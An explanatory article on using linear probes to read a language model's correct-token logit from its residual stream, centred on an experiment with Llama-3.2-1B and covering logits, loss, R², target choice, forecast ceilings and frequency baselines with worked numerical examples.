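# Reading the correct-token logit from a language model's residual stream with linear probes

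## Background on logits, the residual stream and linear probes

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Before computing the probabilities, the model gives each token a raw score, called its logit. The correct token is the one that actually comes next in the text, whether or not the model gave it a high probability, and its logit is the correct-token logit. A high correct-token logit usually means that the model predicted the text well at that point.

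Anyone who runs the model can read the correct-token logit from its output. Whether the logit is also present in the model's activations, the vectors (lists of numbers) it computes along the way, is less obvious. Jacob Drori checked this in a short experiment on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, using a linear probe, one of the simplest statistical fits. Interpreting such an experiment requires knowing how a language model computes its scores and what a probe can and cannot establish.

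### One forward pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A forward pass is one run of the network over a text. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the text "So long and thanks for", which continues with "all". The model processes the five tokens in parallel and predicts the next token at each one. At "long", for example, the correct prediction is "and". The correct outputs are therefore the input shifted by one position, as the blogger nostalgebraist (2020) points out in *interpreting GPT*.

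The first step is a lookup. Every token in the vocabulary has its own row in a large table, the embedding matrix, and the model replaces each token by its row. In the largest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens and each row has 1,600 numbers. This vector then goes through a stack of layers, 48 of them in that model. Each layer has two parts, an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update of the same length and adds it on:

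h′ = h + attention(h and the vectors at earlier positions)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running vector at each position the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

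Attention moves information between positions. Each block has several attention heads working in parallel. At a given position, a head applies a linear map to the vector there and to those at all earlier positions, then takes a weighted average of the results. To set the weights, the head computes a "query" from the current vector and a "key" from each vector it could draw on. The better a key matches the query, the more weight that vector gets. In Jurafsky and Martin's example "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the update at "it" may draw heavily on "chicken" and on "road". The words that would show which one "it" refers to, "was too tired" or "was too wide", come later, so the head can't use them. Attention excludes later positions because otherwise a model in training could copy the next token instead of predicting it.

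The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function (such as setting negative numbers to zero) and multiplies the result by a second matrix. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour, in which attention routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform features and retrieve facts.

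Since the MLP has no access to other positions, information moves between positions only through attention, which reads only the residual stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that the residual stream is the only channel through which the components communicate across layers and positions. A layer's attention block reads what earlier positions held on entry to that layer, so the last layer's output at a position affects only that position's own prediction. The vector at "for" can therefore draw on intermediate states at "thanks", including those entering the last layer, but not on the final logits computed there. If the stream at "for" contains an estimate of how well the model had predicted "for", the layers must have computed it from intermediate states.

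After the last layer, the model normalises the residual stream vector. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that Llama 2 uses RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. If we ignore the learned scaling factors, this keeps the vector's direction but discards its original length, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become roughly (0.85, 1.13).

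The unembedding matrix then turns the normalised vector into logits. It has one column for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is the dot product of the vector with that token's column, which means multiplying the two entry by entry and adding the products. Because the final vector is a sum of contributions, each logit is too. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) uses this to split a logit into the amounts that the embedding, the attention blocks and the MLPs each contribute.

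### From logits to loss

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, "all", "the" and "fish", with unembedding columns (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 1), and the normalised final vector at "for" is (2, 1). The logits are then 5, 3 and 1. The model converts them to probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. The three powers are about 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, which add up to 171.2.

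| Token | Logit | Probability | Log-probability | Loss if this token comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 5 | 0.87 | −0.14 | 0.14 |
| the | 3 | 0.12 | −2.14 | 2.14 |
| fish | 1 | 0.02 | −4.14 | 4.14 |

The log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability. It also equals the logit minus the logarithm of the total, which is 5.14 in this case. The loss, also called surprisal, is the negative log-probability of the correct token. It is near zero when the model gives that token almost all the probability, and it grows without limit as the probability shrinks. Training adjusts the numbers in all the matrices to reduce the average loss over a very large body of text.

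Entropy is the expected loss, the average of the losses for each possible next token, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns to those tokens. Here it is 0.87 × 0.14 + 0.12 × 2.14 + 0.02 × 4.14, or 0.44 with unrounded figures. For three tokens, it can range from 0, when one token has all the probability, to 1.10, when all three are equally likely. Unlike the loss, entropy does not depend on which token comes next. If the text continues with "fish", the loss is 4.14, but the entropy at "for" is still 0.44.

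Unlike log-probabilities, logits have no absolute scale, as Ferrando and colleagues note in a footnote to their 2024 primer. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. This difference matters when estimating either quantity. In a three-token vocabulary, a correct-token logit of 5 means a probability of 0.87 when the other two logits are 3 and 1, but one third when both are also 5.

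The example also shows why the position of the activation matters. The vector (2, 1) at "for" determines all three logits, but not which one is the correct-token logit, because that depends on the next token. The correct-token logit is 5 if the next token is "all" and 1 if it is "fish". Since the vector is the same in both cases, no function of it alone can return both answers. At best, it can return something like an average over the likely continuations. One position later, the residual stream contains the new token's embedding, and attention can bring in information from the previous position.

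### Linear probes, least squares and R²

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) inserted small linear classifiers, or probes, at many points in image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers that measure the temperature in different places. The comparison depends on the network's parameters being frozen, so that fitting a probe does not affect the network.

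Their probes sorted images into classes. When the target is a number, such as a logit, the probe is an ordinary linear regression:

ŷ = w · h + b

Here h is the activation vector, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant and ŷ is the estimate. The standard way to choose w and b is least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared errors over many activations whose true target values are known.

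Take an activation with just one entry, and four positions where that entry is 0, 1, 2 and 3 while the correct-token logit is 1, 3, 2 and 6. The least-squares line is ŷ = 1.4h + 0.9. It predicts 0.9, 2.3, 3.7 and 5.1, and its squared errors add up to 4.2. The natural comparison is a guess that ignores the activation and gives the mean of the targets, 3, every time. That guess has squared errors of 4, 0, 1 and 9, or 14 in all. R² is one minus the ratio of the two sums:

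R² = 1 − 4.2 / 14 = 0.7

The probe accounts for 70% of the variance in the target, but it reduces the root-mean-square error by only about half, from about 1.9 to about 1.0.

A score on the data used to fit the probe also overstates how well the probe predicts new data. Suppose two new positions have activations 1 and 3 and logits 4 and 2. The line predicts 2.3 and 5.1, for a total squared error of 12.5, while predicting the mean of the two new logits for both positions gives an error of only 2. R² is therefore 1 − 12.5/2, or −5.25, which means the probe does far worse on these positions than a constant. The overstatement can be larger with real activations, because a probe on a 1,600-entry vector has 1,601 adjustable numbers and can generally fit that many positions perfectly, whatever the targets are. Only a score on held-out text, which was not used to fit the probe, measures how well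 it predicts new positions.

A more flexible probe, such as a small neural network, would often score higher, but it can also do more computation of its own. Linear probes are used because that extra computation makes it hard to tell whether a high score is due to the activations or to the probe. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) notes that neuroscientists have had the same problem, which they sometimes call "decoding from the retina", because a powerful enough decoder could identify objects from retinal signals even though the retina does not recognise objects.

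The architecture gives another reason to use linear probes. Attention heads and MLPs begin by applying a linear map to the (normalised) residual stream, so later layers could also pick out whatever a linear probe can. Alain and Bengio illustrate why the form of information matters by comparing a picture of a lion with the same picture as a dump of raw computer code. The code contains at least as much information, but only the picture helps someone who needs to flee. Similarly, a linear probe measures how accessible a quantity is in the activations, which is a narrower matter than whether the information is there at all. A low score is therefore weak evidence of absence, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues for probes in general.

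### Decodable is not the same as used

Later layers may not use a quantity even if they could read it from the residual stream. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes the difficulty of telling whether they do to the fact that the model is first trained on its own task and the probe is fitted afterwards for a different one. Fitting the probe doesn't take into account what the model does with the activation. A high score establishes a correlation between the activations and the target, and Barez and colleagues list "the model uses P" among the claims that a probe cannot support without further tests. The information may be left over from an earlier computation and unused by any later component.

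There is good evidence that residual streams carry much more information than the immediate answer requires. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to vision-language models and asked for a one-word answer on whether a particular object was present. Linear probes on the residual stream that produced that word recovered the colours, materials and number of the other objects in the scene with near-ceiling accuracy. The yes-or-no answer did not require these details, but a general-purpose model might well need them for a follow-up question.

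Belinkov also describes a sharper test by Ravichander and colleagues, who trained models on data where some linguistic property had the same value in every example. This made the property useless for the task, but probes could still predict it from the models' activations.

A probe may also succeed by detecting something that merely correlates with its target. Barez and colleagues mention that word frequency correlates with part of speech, so a part-of-speech probe could partly be detecting common words. A probe for the correct-token logit can have the same problem. Models tend to give common tokens higher logits than rare ones, so a probe that only recognised common tokens would achieve some R² without detecting how well the model had predicted the particular token. Control tasks, which repeat the fit with random labels, address the related worry that a probe memorises individual tokens.

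When a linear probe recovers the correct-token logit from the residual stream with a good score on held-out text, there are several possible explanations. The layers may compute an estimate of how well the last prediction went and use it later. They may instead leave the components of such an estimate in the stream as a by-product, which the probe then combines. Or the probe may have found little more than the identity of the token. R² alone does not distinguish between these cases.

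## The Llama-3.2-1B experiment and the choice of target

Drori published the experiment as a short note, *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions*. Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers, a residual stream of 2,048 numbers at each position and, according to Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, the model card, 1.23 billion parameters. The method is simple. Choose a layer and record the residual stream vector x and the correct-token logit at every position t. Then use least squares to fit a linear map that takes the vector at t and estimates the correct-token logit from position t − 1:

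w · x(t) + b ≈ the logit given at position t − 1 to the token at position t

Drori fitted one such map per layer and got an R² above 0.6 for every layer in the second half of the model except the last. At an R² of 0.6, the root-mean-square error is 37% smaller than from always guessing the mean.

"I don't find this result very surprising," Drori wrote. The motive for the experiment was a finding in *Fresh in memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025) that a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B linearly encodes the order in which it was trained on its data. Drori thought differences in loss might explain that finding.

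Drori does not report the dataset, the number of tokens, a held-out split or any baseline. Each of these could change how impressive an R² of 0.6 is. A least-squares probe with 2,048 weights gets an R² of about 2,048/(n − 1) on the n positions used to fit it, even if the target is pure noise. That is 0.20 for 10,000 positions but only 0.002 for a million, so a score on the fitting data could be badly inflated or almost exact, depending on the sample size. The dataset matters because R² is relative to the variance of the target. If the text mixed computer code with prose, and the model gave higher logits in code, part of the probe's score could come from distinguishing code from prose. Without a baseline, such as a probe given only the token at each position, readers cannot tell how much of the 0.6 is related to the quality of the prediction.

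### Which position the probe reads

The "− 1" in the formula means that the probe reads the vector at one token and estimates the logit the model gave that token at the previous position. Take the text "So long and thanks for all". At "for", the three-token model from the worked example gave "all" a logit of 5 and "fish" a logit of 1. Drori's probe reads the vector at "all" and has to return 5. If the text had continued with "fish" instead, the probe would read the vector at "fish" and have to return 1. The probe is therefore backward-looking, because it estimates how well the model predicted a token that is already part of the input.

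A forward-looking probe reads the vector at "for" and is meant to estimate the same number before the next token arrives. In code, the two probes differ only in whether one list is shifted by one place, so it's easy to run the wrong one. The experiment did not test whether Llama-3.2-1B carries an advance estimate of whether its next prediction will be right, though a reader who sees only the note's title could think it did.

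*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) explicitly separates backward-looking quantities from forward-looking ones. It examines Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger relative of Drori's model, and defines several quantities for the activation at position t. One is the surprise of the incoming token under the prediction made at t − 1, which is the log-probability version of Drori's target with the sign reversed. Another is the entropy of the model's prediction at t, which is forward-looking. A third, "excess surprise", is the surprise of the incoming token minus the entropy of the distribution that predicted it, so it is positive when the token is more surprising than average under that distribution.

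For each quantity, they sorted activations into bins from low to high and averaged the activations in each bin. The averages formed an ordered curve for every quantity, whether backward-looking or forward-looking. This makes Drori's result more plausible, because a related model's activations also vary systematically with the surprise of the token just read. But it doesn't provide a comparable score, because averaging within bins removes the scatter that would lower a probe's R².

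### Why forecasts have a ceiling

Even the best forward-looking probe cannot predict all of the variance in the loss, because some of it depends on which token comes next. The vector at "for" is the same whether "all" or "fish" follows.

To see how large this effect can be, suppose there are two equally common kinds of context, each with only two possible tokens. The model gives the two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in lopsided contexts, and 0.5 each in even contexts. The model is calibrated, so tokens it gives a probability of 0.9 occur 90% of the time, and so on.

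| Context | Next token | Share of positions | Loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | the likely one | 45% | 0.105 | 0.325 |
| Lopsided | the unlikely one | 5% | 2.303 | 0.325 |
| Even | either one | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The best possible forecast is the expected loss, which for a calibrated model is the entropy of its output. It is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325 in lopsided contexts and 0.693 in even ones. The law of total variance splits the variance of the loss into a part that such a forecast captures and a part that it can't:

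variance of the loss = variance of the expected loss + average variance of the loss within a context

The two expected losses lie 0.184 on either side of their mean, 0.509, so their variance is 0.184², or 0.034. Within an even context the loss is always 0.693 and has no variance. Within a lopsided context it takes two values that are 2.197 apart, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, so its variance is 0.9 × 0.1 × 2.197² = 0.434. Averaged over both kinds of context, that is 0.217. The total is 0.034 + 0.217 = 0.251, and the best R² is

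0.034 / 0.251 = 0.13

A perfect forecaster therefore leaves 87% of the variance unexplained. Most of this unexplained variance comes from the unlikely token in the lopsided contexts, which appears at only one position in twenty but accounts for 64% of the total variance. A backward-looking probe can in principle reach an R² of 1, because once the next token has arrived, the context and the token together determine the loss exactly.

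The ceiling applies to probes of any complexity and at any layer, because it depends only on the information available when the model reaches that position. Its height depends on the text and the model. If every context were either nearly certain or highly uncertain, expected losses would vary more and the ceiling would be higher. If the model is poorly calibrated, its entropy is no longer the best forecast of its loss, and a probe might do better by correcting for the errors, though it still could not predict which of several possible tokens would come next.

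Real text shows a similar gap. In *Can Entropy Explain Successor Surprisal Effects in Reading?*, van Schijndel and Linzen (2018) asked whether people slow down before a surprising word because they are uncertain about what comes next. They computed the entropy at each word and the surprisal of the next word with the same language model, a recurrent network trained on 90 million words of Wikipedia. Over the ten stories in their corpus, the correlation between the two was 0.454, so the best linear prediction of the loss (the next word's surprisal) from the entropy has an R² of 0.21. Using the entropy of only the five most probable words lowered the correlation to 0.212, or an R² of about 0.04.

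*On the Effect of Anticipation on Reading Times* (2022) describes the relation between surprisal and entropy as strong, based on a rank correlation. The two must be related to some degree, because entropy is the expected value of surprisal. But ranking the words limits the influence of a few extremely surprising ones, whereas R² gives them full weight.

The 2018 network was far weaker than Llama-3.2-1B, so 0.21 is only a rough guide to what a forward-looking probe on the newer model could achieve. Even so, a forward-looking R² of, say, 0.2 might already be the highest achievable, so comparing it with Drori's 0.6 would not show that the model is three times better at evaluating its past predictions than its next one.

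### Logit, log-probability, entropy or a correct top guess

The title of Drori's note refers to the accuracy of predictions, but the probe estimates a raw logit. At least three other targets are possible. With the logits 5, 3 and 1 at "for", their values are as follows.

| Target | If "all" comes next | If "fish" comes next | After adding 10 to every logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct-token logit | 5 | 1 | 15 or 11 |
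| Log-probability of the correct token | −0.14 | −4.14 | unchanged |
| Entropy | 0.44 | 0.44 | unchanged |
| Was the top guess right? | yes | no | unchanged |

The last column shows the main objection to using the logit as the target. Adding 10 to all three logits multiplies every exponential in the softmax by the same factor, so the prediction and the loss stay the same, but the target goes up by 10. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri, 2026) states this in general form. In a model that has learned the true distribution perfectly, each logit equals the token's log-probability plus a constant that can differ from one context to the next.

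The constant causes trouble only if it varies between contexts, since the probe's own constant b would absorb a fixed one. If each logit in the two kinds of context above starts equal to its log-probability, adding 10 to both logits in the lopsided contexts raises the average correct-token logit there to 9.675, while the average in even contexts stays at −0.693. The variance between the two kinds of context rises from 0.034 to 26.87, and the variance within them stays at 0.217. A forward-looking probe that can tell the two kinds of context apart now gets an R² of 0.99, compared with 0.13 when its target is the log-probability, even though it still cannot predict whether the likely or the unlikely token will come. The same shift would inflate the R² of a backward-looking probe that recognised the kind of context and ignored the token.

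Whether this matters in practice depends on how much the shift varies in a given model. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (Kim, 2026) measured the shift as the mean of all the logits at a position. The ordinary training loss doesn't directly control this mean, because the loss changes with a common shift at a rate equal to the sum of the predicted probabilities minus 1, which is always zero. Some developers therefore add a penalty, called Z-loss, to keep the logits from drifting.

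On Wikipedia text, the 99th-percentile size of the shift was about 264 in the smallest GPT-2 and 757 in Pythia-160M, but only 8.5 in GPT-2 Large and 2.7 in Pythia-1B. (Pythia is a family of open models often used in this kind of research.) When Kim subtracted the mean from the logits, every model's average loss stayed the same. The percentiles measure how large the shift gets, not how much it varies between positions. A shift near 264 at every position would not harm a probe. But if a model's logits can be hundreds of units from zero, the shift has room to vary enough to hide log-probability differences of a few units.

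Kim did not measure Llama-3.2-1B, which Meta pretrained partly by using the logits of two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, as targets for each token. Matching the probabilities computed from those logits would have left the shift unconstrained, while matching the logits themselves would have tied it to the larger models' shift. Meta doesn't specify which it did, so the size of the effect in Drori's experiment is unknown. Refitting the probe with log-probability as the target would show how much the shift contributes.

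A linear probe on the normalised final vector can read the shift at the current position exactly, because the mean logit is the dot product of that vector with a fixed vector, the mean unembedding column. Drori's probe needs the shift from one position earlier, which the layers would have to carry forward. But if neighbouring positions tend to have similar shifts, the probe could estimate the earlier shift from the current vector and gain some R² without any information about accuracy.

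The logit still has an advantage as a target because the model computes it with a linear operation. The log-probability also subtracts the logarithm of a sum of exponentials over all 128,256 tokens in this model's vocabulary, so there is less reason to expect a linear probe to recover it. A compromise is to subtract the mean logit at each position, as Kim did. The result is unaffected by shifts common to all the logits and, for any given token, remains a linear function of the final vector. But it isn't a probability. The mean covers the entire vocabulary, including many implausible tokens, while the correct token's probability depends mostly on a few strong competitors.

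Narashiman and colleagues also provide a way to see what a correct-token logit consists of. They sorted the logits at each position from highest to lowest and found that, over the top 2,000, they closely follow a simple rule:

logit of the token ranked r ≈ μ − α log r

Here μ is the level for that context and α is the slope, which averages 1.63 in Llama-3.2-1B. A token ranked tenth therefore has a logit about 3.8 below the top one, which makes it about 43 times less probable. A correct-token logit can be high because the correct token ranks near the top, which reflects accuracy, or because μ is high, which need not reflect accuracy, since μ includes the common shift. An R² for the raw logit combines the two effects.

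Unlike the correct token's logit or log-probability, entropy measures output confidence. The final vector at a position determines it completely, so randomness in the next token does not limit how well a forward-looking probe can predict it. A linear probe may still fail, because entropy is a non-linear function of the logits. A summary of the output distribution can be more informative about expected loss (entropy) than about actual loss. For example, in four models, including the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, Narashiman and colleagues found that the slope α, one such summary, had a correlation of −0.33 with entropy but only −0.21 with the loss on the actual next token.

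Whether the model's top guess was right is the target closest to the everyday meaning of accuracy. It is crude, because a correct token that came a close second with a probability of 0.4 counts the same as one the model had all but ruled out. But this also keeps a few extreme misses from dominating the score. Randomness still limits the R² a probe can reach. In the example with two kinds of context, the top guess is right 90% of the time in one and 50% in the other, and a perfect forecast of these rates has an R² of 0.19.

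Log-probability is the best of the four targets for claims about how well the model predicted a token. It reflects the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, and adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change it.

### Why one vector cannot copy the unembedding

The model computes every logit with a linear map, but this does not make Drori's result trivial, because each token has its own column in the unembedding. A probe on the normalised final vector could recover the logit of "all" by using the column for "all" as its weights. The correct-token logit, however, uses the column for whichever token is correct, such as "all" at one position and "fish" at another, while the probe has the same weights at every position.

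A backward-looking probe does at least have access to the token. Suppose the residual stream at the new token held everything one could want, namely the previous position's final vector and the new token's embedding, side by side. The unembedding columns for "all" and "fish" are (2, 1) and (0, 1), as before, and the previous final vector is either (2, 1) or (−2, 1). The logits to recover are these:

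| Previous final vector | "all" comes next | "fish" comes next |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 5 | 1 |
| (−2, 1) | −3 | 1 |

A linear probe's estimate is the sum of a number that depends on the previous vector and a number that depends on the token, so replacing "all" with "fish" must change the estimate by the same amount in both rows. But the true logit falls by 4 in the first row and rises by 4 in the second. If all four cases are equally common, the best linear probe predicts 3 throughout the first row and −1 throughout the second, for an R² of 0.5. To do better, it would need to multiply the two vectors together, which a linear probe can't do.

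In Drori's experiment, a probe could reach a middling R² even if the model never compared its prediction with the token, because a sum of separate contributions from context and token can explain a fair amount of the variance in the logit. If the probe explains more than any such sum could, the layers before it must have combined context and token information.

Transformers have the means to do this. An attention head takes the dot product of a query at the new token and a key at the previous one, which is the kind of multiplication the probe lacks. Llama-3.2-1B also uses the same table for embedding and unembedding, as Meta notes, so the vector that enters the residual stream when "all" arrives is the same one used to compute the logit for "all" one position earlier. A head could compare this vector with a partly formed prediction at the previous position, although it cannot access the finished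 logit.

Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a mechanism of this type for a different task, distinguishing words the model meant to produce from words that someone else put in its answer. The query would represent the word that appeared, and the key would represent the word the model had been about to produce. Lindsey notes that a model could instead work out from scratch, at the new token's position, how likely that token was given the preceding text. In those experiments, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 seemed to refer back to their earlier predictions. No one has shown which of the two Llama-3.2-1B does, and a backward-looking probe could succeed in either case.

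How hard the combining step is for a model depends on how much context it involves. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) contains a useful way to divide up the log-probability of a token:

log-probability of "all" after "thanks for" = log-probability of "all" alone + what "for" adds + what "thanks" adds once "for" is known

The first term is the unigram log-probability, which reflects only how common the token is. Each later term is a pointwise mutual information (PMI), the amount by which one more word of context raises or lowers the log-probability. The sum is exact and extends to contexts of any length.

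Linear probes on Pythia-1B estimated these terms for the token being read, so they are backward-looking, like Drori's. On test data, R² was 0.89 for the unigram log-probability, 0.63 for what the previous token adds and 0.18 for what the token before that adds. These figures don't carry over directly to Drori's experiment, because the targets are based on at most three tokens, whereas Drori's model can use the whole preceding text. But they show that a linear probe can estimate some parts of a log-probability much better than others, and the probes here did best on the part that requires no context.

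## Fitting the probe and subtracting what token frequency explains

A backward-looking probe has access to the token, so part of its R² may reflect only how common that token is. The size of this part varies with the text and the model, and whether researchers detect it depends on how they fit the probe and which baselines they compare it with.

### The procedure

The first step is to run the frozen model over a large body of text and save the residual stream vector after the chosen layer at every position, along with the logit and log-probability that the model gives to the token that comes next in the text.

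A backward-looking probe then needs the saved scores shifted by one position, so that the score for "all" is paired with the vector at "all". The first token drops out because no earlier position predicted it. Two quick checks catch most alignment mistakes. First, the negative mean of the saved log-probabilities should equal the model's loss on the text. Second, a probe on the embedding layer, where the vector depends only on the current token, should estimate that token's unigram log-probability well. If the vectors are off by one position, this probe gets the wrong token's vector and will fit much worse.

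The next step is to subtract the average activation from every activation and the average target from every target, taking both averages from the fitting data only. Skipping this step can ruin the result. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, a November 2026 study of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B by Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, provides an example. They fitted their probes by gradient descent, which starts near zero and adjusts the weights and the constant b in many small steps. With their settings, b moves by about 0.001 per step. The probe for unigram log-probability took about 1,460 steps, so b could only reach roughly −1.5, while the average target was −6.93. That leaves the predictions more than 5 too high on average.

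When the targets were not centred, R² in Pythia-1B fell from 0.86 to −2.87. The correlation between predictions and targets barely changed, from 0.94 to 0.93, because a constant error does not affect correlation. Across both models and the three targets whose averages b could not reach, R² with uncentred targets ranged from −2.99 to −1.19, while the correlation changed by at most 0.02.

Also leaving the activations uncentred hides the problem. Activations share a large component, and gradient descent can use the weights along it as a substitute for b. In a sample of layers and training stages of Pythia-410M, leaving the activations uncentred raised the median R² for unigram log-probability from −2.75 to 0.66. But the weights then point partly in a direction unrelated to the target, which is a problem for anyone who later edits activations along the probe's direction. An exact least-squares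 solution, such as Drori's, avoids these problems as long as the fit includes a constant.

A probe with 2,048 weights also needs either a lot of data or a penalty on large weights. If the ideal weights would account for 60% of the variance, a fit on 10,000 independent positions without a penalty would typically give an R² of only about 0.50 on new ones, against almost 0.60 with a million. Positions in the same document are not independent, so the real requirement is higher. Ridge regression is the usual remedy. It minimises

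sum of squared errors + λ × sum of squared weights

where a larger λ pulls the weights closer to zero. Choose λ on a separate portion of the data, never on the test set.

The way the data is split matters even more. With a random split, "the" appears in both the fitting and test data, so the probe can do well on the test data by memorising the average logit of "the". Assigning each token type (a vocabulary entry, as opposed to one occurrence of it) entirely to one set or the other prevents this. Wang and colleagues put 80% of types in the fitting set and 20% in the test set, which gave their unigram probe 37,287 occurrences for fitting and 7,996 for testing. For the correct-token logit, each document should also stay entirely in one set. Neighbouring positions share a topic and may share a shift in their logits, so fitting on some positions in a document could improve the probe's test results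 on others.

The last step is to repeat the whole procedure with several random splits and report each layer's held-out R² with its spread. A handful of very common tokens make up much of any text, so the score may depend on whether "the" and the comma land in the training set or the held-out set. Wang and colleagues trained each probe from three random seeds but used the same split of token types each time, so the spread across their seeds doesn't include this variation. Repeating the procedure takes little compute, since their n-gram probes took about 45 GPU-hours for two models at 19 stages of training, or a little over one GPU-hour per model and stage.

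### What probes recover from n-gram statistics

Wang and colleagues were mainly interested in when, during training, a model acquires various concepts. Five of their twelve probe targets are statistics of the token being read, taken from counts of n-grams (runs of n tokens) in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They come from the split of a log-probability into a unigram term and PMI terms, which follows from the chain rule of probability. Written out for "all" after "thanks for", it is

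log p(all | thanks for) = log p(all) + log [p(all | for) / p(all)] + log [p(all | thanks for) / p(all | for)]

The intermediate probabilities cancel, so the two sides are always equal. If, for example, "all" has a probability of 0.3% in general, 6% after "for" and 36% after "thanks for", the terms are −5.81, 3.00 and 1.79, which add up to −1.02, the logarithm of 0.36.

The probes' held-out scores at the end of training, taking the best layer for each target, were as follows.

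| Target for the token being read | R², Pythia-1B | R², Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram log-probability | 0.886 | 0.890 |
| Bigram log-probability (one token of context) | 0.824 | 0.835 |
| Trigram log-probability (two tokens of context) | 0.764 | 0.758 |
| Bigram PMI (what the previous token adds) | 0.625 | 0.644 |
| Trigram PMI (what the token before that adds) | 0.179 | 0.157 |

The last row shows that the probe picks up little of what the earlier of the two context tokens contributes to trigram log-probability. Most of the 0.764 for that target must therefore come from token frequency and the immediately preceding token. Taken alone, that score would overstate what the probe captures about two-token context. The same could be true of any probe for a model's log-probability, since that quantity has the same structure with more terms.

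The unigram result is the cleanest of the five because none of the test tokens appeared in the fitting data, so a probe can only succeed on them if the model encodes frequency in much the same way for all tokens. The bigram and trigram tests are less strict. Each test pair was new, but Wang and colleagues kept only the 451 of 1,035 pairs whose tokens had both appeared in the fitting data, so a probe could still have memorised something about each token separately.

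Bigram PMI may still depend on token frequency. Since no probability can exceed 1, context can raise the log-probability of a token that makes up 5% of the text by at most 3.0, but it can raise that of a one-in-a-million token by up to 13.8. Rare tokens can therefore have much larger PMIs, so a probe that detected only rarity would probably predict PMI to some extent. Regressing PMI on unigram log-probability would show how much of the 0.625 comes from rarity.

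Picking the best layer also makes the weakest result look better. For trigram PMI in Pythia-1B, the median R² over layers and later training stages was 0.04, although the median correlation was 0.45. A correlation of 0.45 would give an R² of about 0.20 if the predictions had the right scale and mean. The probes therefore captured some information about this term but estimated its value poorly.

The study's own measure, Concept Energy, is how much of the gradient of the next-token loss with respect to the activations lies along a probe's direction. This gradient indicates the directions in which a small change to the activations would affect the loss most. The study compares each probe's Concept Energy with that of a probe trained on random labels. From training step 64 onwards in Pythia-1B, the probe for unigram log-probability scored higher than the random-label probe in 98% of combinations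 of layer and training stage, compared with only 62% for trigram PMI. The loss is thus unusually sensitive to changes along the direction that encodes frequency, but Wang and colleagues caution that this does not establish that the model uses the concept.

They also found that the models' predictions were closest to plain token frequencies at step 128 of 143,000 in Pythia-1B and step 256 in Pythia-410M, then moved away from them as the models learned to use context. Frequency remained easy to decode from the activations throughout training. A probe can therefore find a strong frequency signal in a model long after its predictions have stopped resembling token frequencies.

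### How mostly frequency can add up to 0.6

Suppose, as an invented example, that the correct-token logit has a variance of 10, with 6 units from token frequency and 4 from context, and that the two parts are uncorrelated. A probe that recovers 90% of the frequency variance and 15% of the context variance accounts for 5.4 + 0.6 = 6 units. Its R² is therefore 0.6, about the level that Drori's probes passed in the later layers. A probe that recovers a third of the frequency variance and all of the context variance has the same R², since it accounts for 2 + 4 = 6 units. Only the second probe contains much information about how well the model predicted the token in its context.

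The results for Pythia make the first kind of probe plausible, but they can't show which kind Drori found. Wang and colleagues used counts from Wikipedia as their targets, while Drori used the model's own output. They also fitted their probes only to n-grams that occur at least twice in their sample, which leaves out many of the surprising sequences that produce the largest losses. Their models also come from a different family and were trained on different text.

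Mixing corpus counts with a model's probabilities also causes problems. *Revisiting the Estimation of Unigram Surprisal in Computational Psycholinguistics* (Hopton, Re and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "The soup was seasoned with", followed by "salt" or "coriander". The language model mGPT assigns the two words surprisals of 2.96 and 8.58. If the unigram surprisals come from a standard word-frequency database, the PMIs are 11.66 and 11.52, so the context seems to raise the probability of both words about equally. If they come from mGPT itself, the PMIs are 16.67 and 22.94, so the context raises the probability of "coriander" much more.

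Hopton and colleagues estimate the model's own unigram probabilities from how often each word appears in text sampled from it. Anyone subtracting the frequency term from a model's log-probability should do the same. A regression that fits a coefficient for corpus frequency is less sensitive to the mismatch between corpus and model frequencies, because the coefficient can correct for differences in scale, but not for individual words that are more common in one source than in the other.

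### Baselines from the token and from counts

The simplest baseline is the same probe fitted to the embedding layer. The vector there encodes the current token but not its context, so the score measures how much of the target a linear map can predict from that token alone. Subtracting this score from a later layer's score can be misleading.

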